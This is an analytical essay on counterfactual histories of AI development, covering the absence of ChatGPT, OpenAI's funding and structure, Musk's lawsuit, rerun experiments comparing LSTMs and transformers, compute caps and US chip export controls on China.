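*The ChatGPT Moment*, an essay from mid-2026, starts from a much smaller change to history, in which OpenAI exists and trains GPT-3 but never launches ChatGPT. According to the essay, the launch set off a race that drew in trillions of dollars, so without it AI would have improved more slowly and other kinds of AI would have received more money. Google had its own language models but was wary of harming its search business.

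The essay leaves open whether a world without ChatGPT would be better, but argues that AI would probably have been harder to resist there. Insurers, employers and security agencies would still have used AI to score and watch people, but those people would have had no chance to try the technology and learn its limits. AI would then have hit society "like a rogue wave". Safety research would have had no more support than it has now, because the danger would have seemed abstract.

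This resembles the end of the quiet timeline, although OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all survive. If the absence of a single product is enough to keep AI hidden, the quiet timeline removes more than it needs to. The two accounts differ on speed, though. In the quiet timeline, the delay would disappear by about 2028, while in the essay a different kind of breakthrough might have come "possibly much later", with nothing like a hardware overhang to make up the time.

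The essay's argument is weak where it moves from "OpenAI does not launch ChatGPT" to "nobody launches a chatbot". Anthropic had existed since 2021, so Google's caution can't explain why no company launches one. The essay also dates the start of the race to GPT-3, when it became clear that the winning strategy was to "go big", and later credits the race to ChatGPT. If GPT-3 started the race, removing ChatGPT would take away public attention and some investment but wouldn't stop the race. The essay may be describing two races, one among researchers in 2020 and one among investors after 2022. In that case, the missing launch would have slowed spending more than research, at least at first.

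### The $30 million grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics later asked whether the grant had helped start the AI race. OpenAI already existed, so the dispute is about whether it would have lasted long enough without the grant to attract Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019.

Someone who thought the grant might have been decisive compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a large investor. With $n$ million dollars, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^n$. The effect of a $30 million grant therefore depends on the laboratory's other funding. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk put in $38 million during OpenAI's first years. If that was all OpenAI had,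 the grant would have raised its chance from about 32 to about 50 per cent. If it could have drawn on the full $1 billion its founders announced, success was almost certain without the grant.

The other side rejected the urn analogy. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, had seen investors there respond to a good story and modest interim results. On this account, OpenAI would have needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million, not a breakthrough worth $1 billion. Without the grant, it would have looked for investors sooner and perhaps become a commercial company sooner, so a grant made for the sake of safety might have slightly delayed that change. The connecting principle would then fail, because investors would have replaced the grant money.

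The grant also came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which was its main purpose, so a history without the grant removes both money and influence. One defender imagined that the grant had sped up the race by 0.001 per cent and made OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on safety, and called that an excellent trade. But the same person thought the real acceleration was much larger. A critic would have weighed a speed-up of 0.1 per cent more heavily than the gain in safety, and nobody in the exchange measured either effect.

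### Where the researchers would have gone

Holden Karnofsky, who took the board seat, later said in an interview that OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of AI than the company that would otherwise have been doing similar work. His baseline for comparison is a world in which another company replaces OpenAI. Critics who say that OpenAI lost the world several years usually compare it with a world where nobody does its work.

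In a third possible history, OpenAI does not exist and its researchers work elsewhere. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that Google had offered him $6 million a year to work for DeepMind when he chose OpenAI instead, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). If nobody had founded OpenAI, he would quite likely have accepted a job of this kind.

Suppose large language models would have come 24 months later if OpenAI's researchers had left the field, but only 6 months later if Google had employed them. OpenAI then sped up AI by two years relative to the first baseline, but the organisation itself accounts for only six months relative to the second. The defender of the grant estimated that safety-minded people working at OpenAI sped up AI by six months to three years. That estimate has the same ambiguity, since those people might have worked at another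 laboratory and OpenAI might have hired others in their place.

The choice of baseline can affect research and products differently. With Sutskever and his colleagues on staff, Google might have built a model like GPT-3 at about the same time but kept it from the public to protect its search engine. AI would have been no less capable, but most people would have heard about it later. Anyone who uses this history to forecast the effect of closing a laboratory today also has to assume where its staff would go, because they would presumably look for other jobs.

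### OpenAI under another structure

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit also raised the question of how the laboratory would have developed if it had been organised differently. Musk told the court that he could have founded OpenAI as a company and chose not to. Quartz (2026) reported that he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary, "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog". However, Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that in 2017 the founders had discussed a subsidiary in which he would have had a majority stake and almost complete control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk had also pushed for a merger with Tesla.

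OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Sutskever agreed that it needed "a lot of dollars" for computing. In testimony reported in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he said that donations had brought in some money, but that the consensus was to become a for-profit. This supports the view that OpenAI would have trained smaller models if it had relied on donations. But both sources had reasons to defend the restructuring, since Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth $7 billion and the lawyers were trying to win a case.

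An older document, an email Musk wrote in December 2018, may be more reliable because he wrote it before anyone knew how OpenAI would fare. He wrote that OpenAI had a zero per cent chance of mattering against competitors such as DeepMind without a wholesale overhaul, according to another report by Quartz (2026). This undercuts any claim of his that the original non-profit would have done as well. OpenAI's later success does not refute the forecast, because OpenAI did overhaul itself, creating a profit-making arm in 2019. The email also does not show what would have happened to OpenAI inside Tesla, where researchers might have spent their time on self-driving cars.

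Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 per cent of the OpenAI non-profit's value to Musk, based on Musk's share of early donations, his other contributions, his stake in his later AI company xAI, and a 2017 table of proposed shareholdings. In *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected that the table described a company nobody had created and assumed a $100 million investment that Musk never made. They added that Wazzan gave no shares to other contributors and ignored causation. He had credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, but admitted under questioning that he did not know who Kingma was.

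Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed the testimony in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She held that a damages expert may assume causation and then calculate the amount, and that complaints about convenient choices of evidence affect how much weight the testimony deserves. That may be sound law, but a percentage calculated this way does not show what would have happened without Musk. Counterfactual effects, unlike shares of credit, need not add up to 100 per cent. If OpenAI needed both Musk's money and Sutskever's research to survive, removing either man removes all of its value. If another donor would have stepped in, removing Musk changes little, however much he gave.

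The court never decided any of this, because the jury's finding against Musk rested only on his missing a three-year deadline to sue (Fortune, 2026). The verdict came an hour into Wazzan's testimony in a separate hearing on remedies (Schrager, Daily Journal). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

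The trial did add detail to one alternative that needs only a small change to the past. In testimony reported by CTech, Sutskever confirmed that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership. According to *The ChatGPT Moment*, Anthropic declined. A history in which it accepts changes only one decision, and people considered that option at the time, so it would meet even Ferguson's strict rule. The historian would still have to decide what OpenAI's employees did next. They were in revolt over Altman's dismissal and Microsoft was making contingency plans, so Anthropic might have acquired OpenAI's models but lost most of the people who built them.

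## Experiments that train the architectures history passed over

In a rerun experiment, researchers train an abandoned architecture and measure how well it performs. This is possible because the architecture still works, whereas nobody can go back to November 2023 to see what OpenAI's employees would have done under Anthropic's leadership.

### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers usually compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better one cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an LSTM needs 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach some level of error and a transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the transformer's gain is 3. The gain might be 2 or 20 at another level of error, so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT define it as a function $f(C)$ of the training compute $C$ that the old method uses. The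 new method reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$.

Suppose $f(C)$ is 3 at every scale. A laboratory without the new method then needs three times as much compute to match its rivals. If everyone's compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate in Gundlach's calculations, the laboratory stays about nine months behind for as long as the growth lasts. If $f(C)$ rises with compute, the laboratory falls further behind every year, even if nobody improves the new method.

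An advantage that grows with the training budget can also look like continuing invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the transformer stays the same from 2018 to 2025, but its advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 training budgets than at 2018 ones. Someone who compared each year's models with LSTMs would wrongly record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years. In Gundlach's figures, the advantage of the latest transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over plainer transformers doesn't grow.

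### Taking a transformer apart

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. To find the improvements responsible, Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and undid one improvement at a time, a method called ablation.

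Most of the effects were small. Returning the normalization step, which keeps the network's internal numbers in range, to its original place raised the compute needed by 87 per cent. Using the original way of encoding word order raised it by 44 per cent, and using an older version of the formula that each unit applies to its input raised it by 17 per cent. Older learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5 per cent.

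Undoing four of the improvements together raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold increase expected if these effects multiplied. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T Ford's engine into a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in the Model T, because nothing around it would fit.

Someone who removes a single improvement from today's transformer will overstate how much its absence would have hurt performance in 2018, because researchers then would have chosen the other parts to work without it.

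Even with every tested improvement, the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same error at this small scale. The team then multiplied this figure by estimates from other research for three things it had not tested: about twofold for models that use only part of the network for each word, threefold for better training text, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 in Ho's 22,000 unaccounted for.

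### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach's team trained both architectures at many sizes to find out whether the gap widens with scale. The models ranged from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers, and all trained on the same collection of web pages. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and based the LSTM on a strong 2017 recipe. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

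They then fitted a scaling law to each architecture. The exponent $b$, which is larger when error falls faster with compute, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer close to the 2017 design, and 0.093 for a modern one. Using ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable error by about 14 per cent in an LSTM and about 19 per cent in either transformer.

This small difference compounds as compute grows. To match the transformer's error, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 21-fold, so the ratio between the two roughly doubles.

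With the 2017 design, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs about 29 times as much compute as the transformer when the transformer uses 10¹⁷ operations, and about 77 times as much when it uses 2 × 10¹⁸. At 1.3 × 10²², the budget the paper assumes for 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much.

That last figure depends on how the transformer's trainers divide their compute between a larger model and more text. It is based on a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. Under the corrected rule, the transformer does better, and the gap in 2023 becomes a factor of 1,309.

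Extrapolation limits how far these numbers can be trusted. The largest models in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure extends the curves to about 130,000 times that amount. Even the 29-fold gap is partly an extrapolation, because an LSTM would need nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to match a transformer at 10¹⁷, and the team trained no LSTM with that much compute.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate when the curves are extrapolated this far. The paper puts the total gain from all algorithms by 2023 at 3,360-fold. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were a quarter smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would fall to 485-fold or rise to 35,860-fold. The curves fit the measured points very closely, but they may not stay straight beyond them.

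Earlier research on the exponents is mixed. The paper cites a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol, in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs. But in a 2022 study of machine translation, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

The experiments may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and the paper acknowledges that a comparable effort might improve how LSTMs scale. Training also traced each LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use all 128 tokens of a passage. On the other hand, 128 tokens is very short, and a transformer's ability to look directly at distant words should help it more in longer passages.

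Counting operations also leaves out the time LSTMs lose by reading words one at a time, so their real disadvantage may be larger than the figure of 352.

### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues measured the transformer's contribution without training any new models. They collected results for 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks like the LSTM, and fitted a statistical model that related each one's error to its size, training text and date. After allowing for these factors, transformers had about 4.6 per cent less removable error, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7).

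This is far below 352, but Ho's method was less able to detect a widening gap. Its statistical model assumes that being a transformer reduces the error by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain rises only from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. The published record is therefore compatible with a growing gap, though it doesn't establish one. Ho and colleagues warned that older architectures can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, and that some innovations may bring little benefit until models are large.

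The one real advantage of the statistical approach is that it uses models built by teams who had a reason to get the best out of their own architectures. A researcher in 2025 has no such stake in making an LSTM perform well. But few teams ever trained a very large LSTM, so there are almost no models to compare at the scale that matters most.

In a direct comparison from 2020, cited by Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent system to translate English to French equally well. This figure falls between the other two and includes the effect of three years of other improvements.

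### From gaps to years

A gap in compute becomes a delay if budgets keep growing. If they grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, closing a $g$-fold gap takes $\ln g / \ln 4.1$ years.

| Estimate | Gap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, all scales | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Fitted curves at 2 × 10¹⁸ operations | 77 | 3.1 |
| Fitted curves for 2023, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 4.2 |
| Fitted curves for 2023, with the corrected rule | 1,309 | 5.1 |

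On the third line, a world with only LSTMs would produce the equivalent of a 2023 transformer in 2027. The delay lengthens by about four months every year because the gap grows by about 63 per cent a year and compute by 310 per cent.

The estimates differ less in years than in compute, because each doubling of the gap adds only about half a year. Ho's wide interval corresponds to a delay of 0.8 to 2.7 years. For the total gain from all algorithms, the range from 485 to 35,860 corresponds to 4.4 to 7.4 years. If the assumptions behind the conversion hold, a historian can therefore say with some confidence that the delay would have been years rather than months or decades.

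The four-year estimate assumes that investment would have grown as it did, although LSTMs would have given companies less for their money. If compute had only doubled each year, closing a 352-fold gap in compute would have taken about eight and a half years.

The conversion does not require other progress to stop. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a 2026 model that matches it at about a six-hundredth of the training cost. It guesses that better text accounts for a factor of 8, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning algorithms for 5 and more efficient chip use for 2.5. Better text and cheaper chips would presumably have helped LSTMs too, speeding up both histories and leaving the delay between them much the same. More efficient chip use is less certain to carry over, since much of that work suits the transformer in particular.

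The calculation also assumes that nobody would have invented a substitute for the transformer. This is probably its weakest part, because a plain LSTM was never the only alternative.

### An LSTM with one attention head

In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), the independent researcher Stephen Merity tried to find out what the field might have built without the transformer. He imagined that the transformer's inventors had decided not to publish. He doubted that research would have stalled until somebody reconstructed their design, and expected progress in neighbouring areas instead.

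Merity took an LSTM and added a single attention head, a component that compares the current position in a text with earlier ones and retrieves relevant information from them. Transformers of the time used dozens or hundreds of these heads. Attention was older than the transformer, and Merity's version resembled ones that he and others had added to recurrent networks in 2016 and 2017. He trained his model in his apartment on one graphics chip in about a day.

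The test was to predict the text of Wikipedia one character at a time, scored in bits per character, where lower is better. Merity's model, an LSTM with an attention head, scored 1.076, and a transformer of similar size scored 1.06. Without the attention head, Merity's LSTM scored 1.33. That gap exaggerates the benefit of attention, because he kept the settings chosen for the version with attention and did not retune them. Another team's LSTM, which had no attention, scored 1.146.

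The best transformers were already ahead, with a model nearly twice as large scoring 0.99. But Merity's results would have beaten many earlier transformers, and he wondered what would have happened if the field had seen his results two years sooner and put its engineering effort into LSTMs.

This makes the delay of four or five years look too long. The LSTM in Gundlach's experiments has no attention, but researchers were already combining the two when the transformer appeared and would surely have continued without it. However, Merity trained his model at only one size, about 50 million parameters, so his result doesn't show whether it would have matched the transformer at a thousand times the compute. Bansal found that a mixture of transformer and LSTM scales about as well as a transformer, which is encouraging, but half of that mixture is a transformer.

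Merity's rerun also benefited from some of the history it was meant to exclude. One of its layers is adapted from a transformer layer, and he knew what score he had to reach.

### A recurrent network that beats transformers

A more powerful substitute, the redesigned recurrent network xLSTM, came later. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM in the 1990s.

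They trained 672 models, ranging from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. Their smallest run used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than ten times as many as the largest in Gundlach's experiments, and all the runs together used about as much compute as training GPT-3. They trained both architectures on the same text with the same recipe. xLSTM had the lower error at every level of compute, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

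This is because a transformer compares every token with the others, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples this part of the work, while in xLSTM the work only doubles. The compute that xLSTM saves can go into a larger model, and the best xLSTM for a given compute budget was indeed larger than the best transformer.

This advantage depends partly on the test. The main comparison used passages of 8,192 tokens, while GPT-3 processed 2,048 at a time. With shorter passages, the transformer would have wasted less computation. The transformers also used a standard 2023 design, without the later refinement of using only part of the network for each word. Beck and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions or write programs. They also developed xLSTM, so they probably knew better how to get good results from it than from the transformer.

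Still, the result rules out the strong claim that large language models were impossible without the transformer, because it shows that a recurrent network can learn from trillions of tokens and keep improving. If laboratories had known how to build xLSTM in 2017, they might have made nearly as much progress without the transformer.

Researchers in a history without transformers might not have found xLSTM, because much of it comes from the history in which transformers won. Its layers alternate with simple feed-forward layers, as a transformer's do. Unlike the original LSTM, it can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The training recipe, the filtered web text, the method of comparing models at equal compute, and the confidence that a model with 7 billion parameters would be worth the expense all came from a field that had spent years making transformers larger.

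Even the problem that xLSTM solves arose partly from the transformer. Beck and colleagues present xLSTM as a way to avoid the growing amount of computation that attention needs as passages get longer. Researchers who had only LSTMs would instead have needed to make their networks train faster on parallel chips. They might have arrived at a similar design, since a recurrent network that works in parallel solves both problems, but they might equally have arrived at a different one.

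The timing is just as uncertain. xLSTM appeared in 2024, when most of the field was working on transformers. Without transformers, far more people would have been trying to improve recurrent networks, which suggests an earlier date. But they would have had fewer ideas to borrow and no rival architecture to compare their results with. If a comparable design had arrived in 2020, AI progress might have fallen two or three years behind and then caught up quickly on chips that companies had already bought. If it had arrived in 2024, the delay in the table would be about right for most of the period.

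### New programs on old computers

Other reruns do the opposite and pair a modern method with an old machine. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, from August 2020, examined what a modern chess program could have done on computers from Deep Blue's time.

The experimenter had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, play thousands of games against versions of itself with less computing time, to measure how its strength declined as computing power fell. After matching the results to the speeds of old processors, the experimenter concluded that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

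A year later the same person repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The earlier test had relied on general ratings of processor speed, while the new one used measurements of how many chess positions Stockfish could examine per second on old machines. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers reached that level in about 2006, so there was a hardware overhang of up to ten years.

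The experimenter's correction changed one step in the conversion from computing power to dates, and that removed three years from the result. The calculation of the transformer's delay has a similar step, which nobody can check by running Stockfish.

As with the transformer, the advantage of the new software depends on scale. On 1980s computers, the gap between old and new programs shrinks, because a very slow machine can do little with any program. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered a prize of up to $10,000 for experiments on this question. If better programs are mostly adaptations to faster machines, they could not have arrived much earlier than those machines.

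Nobody wrote Stockfish in 1997 also for a practical reason, which is that computers of the time could have run the finished program but were too slow for the work of developing it. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of quick games. A good desktop processor of 2021 examines more than 500 times as many positions per second as one from 1999, so a test that takes an hour now would have taken about three weeks then.

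### The 1989 digit reader

Ho and colleagues also describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt and retrained one of the earliest practical neural networks in 2022. Yann LeCun and others had first trained it in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on a laptop in 2022.

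The original images seem to be lost, so he made a substitute from a similar collection. His copy of the network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original. He then added techniques from the intervening 33 years without making the network larger. These included a better way to score its mistakes and shifting the images slightly to add variety. The errors fell to 32, about 60 per cent fewer than in his copy.

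Training the improved version in 1989 would have been possible but slow. It needs almost four times as much training, so it would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three. The hardware would have allowed LeCun's team to make 60 per cent fewer errors, but they lacked the ideas, which Karpathy had from hindsight.

When Karpathy shrank an image transformer to about the size of the 1989 network, it did worse than the older design. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 1989 and tested it on this problem would have had good reason to drop it. A history in which the transformer arrives decades early would therefore require not only an early inventor but also either computers large enough to show its value or a researcher stubborn enough to ignore the first results.

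### What people would have tried

Reruns establish what was technically possible, but not what researchers would have done. For example, OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and text when training transformers was mistaken, and researchers corrected it only in 2022, even though a better division required no new architecture or extra compute. Gundlach estimates that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, or nearly a year of growth in compute.

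*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake took so long to find because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs at different sizes. Both reasons would apply more strongly to an untried architecture, whose supporters would first have to persuade somebody to pay for the runs.

Fashion also affects which architectures researchers improve. When Merity worked on his LSTM in 2019, many of his friends in research told him to give up on a dead technology. Without transformers, they would have had no reason to say so, and thousands of people would have worked on the LSTM for years. No experiment today can reproduce that effort or show which improvements those people would have found first.

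## Research records on compute limits, chip controls and independent invention

Research papers are another kind of evidence. They usually describe the experiments in enough detail to work out how much compute each discovery took, and their publication dates show how long rivals needed to match it.

### The cost of 36 innovations

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used such records to estimate what a cap on compute would have prevented. His *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. All of them were used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

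The transformer's inventors used only one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the number it took to train GPT-2 (about 2 × 10²¹). Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. But some need many chips for a short time. One method of dividing a model among chips needed hardware more than 5,000 times as fast as the machine used for the transformer.

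Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if nobody had been allowed to use more operations than it took to train GPT-2. The same was true with a limit of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many laboratories used to train models in 2023 and 2024. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

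The overall figure of one half hides a large change over time, which appears when the innovations in Barnett's list are grouped by date.

| Date of innovation | Number | Within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

A cap at this level would have excluded very little before 2022 and everything in 2024. The result for eight H100s has a similar weakness, because Barnett could identify the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, none of which dates from 2024.

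The later innovations may have needed less compute than they used. Excluding the nine that took almost none, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, but researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a compute cap they would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. However, DeepSeek had strong reasons to economise, and four of its five innovations from 2024 still took more than 40 times as much compute as training GPT-2.

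The estimates also leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each innovation built on, and later tests on larger models, and counting these would raise them. However, Barnett's totals combine many training runs, so a cap on the size of a single run would have excluded fewer innovations than a cap on the total.

### What the innovations were worth

Barnett's count gives equal weight to the transformer and a better way to remove duplicate lines from web pages. The effect of losing half the list could therefore range from very small to nearly total, depending on which half was lost.

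Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort innovations by whether their benefit depends on scale. Compute-independent innovations help about as much in small training runs as in large ones. Compute-dependent innovations help little or even hurt in small runs but help a lot in large ones. The researchers class the transformer and mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, as compute-dependent. Using published results, they estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts. The compute-independent innovations they examined had much smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for rotary embeddings, a newer way to encode word order.

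Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain came from compute-dependent innovations. He doesn't explain his calculation, and the result depends on how one compares the gains. Multiplying the team's lowest estimates for the transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention (which compares each word with only some of the others) gives 672. Multiplying the two main compute-independent gains gives 2.8. Comparing these numbers directly suggests a share above 99 per cent, but gains that multiply are better compared by their logarithms, which give a share of about 86 per cent.

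The two papers measure different things, so either figure does not necessarily undermine Barnett's conclusion. Barnett measures the compute used to make a discovery, while Sanderson and his colleagues classify a discovery by the scale at which it helps most. They acknowledge that researchers often find compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. The transformer shows how much these two scales can differ. The lower end of their estimate, 20, comes from a translation model trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a six-hundredth of GPT-2's compute. A cap at GPT-2's level would therefore have allowed researchers to discover the transformer and benefit from it considerably, but without the additional advantage that Gundlach and colleagues expect at larger scales.

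Sanderson and colleagues also trained small copies of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps, with and without each innovation. They calculated the gain from each innovation by comparing how many steps the two versions needed to reach the same error.

| Change to the model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
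| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data, which saves time but does not reduce the number of operations. It cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

The combined gain of about 3.5-fold is the paper's main evidence that AI could improve without more compute. Training compute has been growing 4.1-fold a year, so this gain is equivalent to about eleven months of growth. But the gain fell to 1.8-fold, or five months of growth, when the model roughly doubled in size, although the paper classes all three innovations as compute-independent. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps needed to train the larger model fully, so some of the gain may come from faster learning at the start.

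The results for the compute-dependent methods are even less reliable. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the unmodified version. Their gains should therefore be at least 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96.

How long a compute cap would stay effective depends on how quickly algorithms improve under it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a government caps training runs at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs. Such a model would fit under the cap after about two years at the slower rate, and after less than seven months at the faster rate. Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict research as well as chips. However, the estimates mostly describe years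 when researchers' compute was growing, and progress under a cap might be slower.

### Chip controls since 2022

American export controls are the closest real example of a cap on compute, although they apply to one country and have changed repeatedly. They began in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In October 2022 the United States also restricted AI chips, including Nvidia's A100.

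Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data with one another more slowly. Chinese companies could buy these chips for a year, until the United States restricted them too. The companies could then buy the much slower H20 until April 2025.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that officials had approved 879,000 by the end of May, of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the official records list the approved chips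 as "Approved, not shipped".

The Chinese government then restricted imports itself, to make its companies less dependent on American technology. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and Nvidia had stopped sending more.

Until 19 November, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. Under an American rule that took effect that day, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the commerce secretary considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on, according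 to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

### China without the controls

Estimating how much compute the chip controls have denied China requires knowing how much it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million of these abroad, 0.90 million come from Chinese manufacturers, 0.46 million are legal imports and 0.45 million are smuggled. The figures for renting and smuggling are the least certain. News of a single smuggling case raised the smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

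According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes rented and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure, which includes both, is about 14 per cent of the world's supply.

*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the most explicit account of how China might have developed without US export controls. In it, SMIC receives its first advanced lithography machine in 2019 and buys many more, the Chinese government invests heavily, and SMIC becomes the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Western companies invest less because they expect Chinese competition to lower their profits. The article gives no figure for the compute China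 would have had.

Each of these steps is plausible, but owning the machines doesn't guarantee success. Intel and Samsung could both buy them, and neither came close to TSMC in AI chips. The account also depends on removing the restrictions on both machines and chips. Without only the October 2022 chip rules, SMIC would still have lacked ASML's best machines. Chinese companies would mostly have bought more from Nvidia, which had about 90 per cent of China's AI compute market before the controls, according to Epoch AI.

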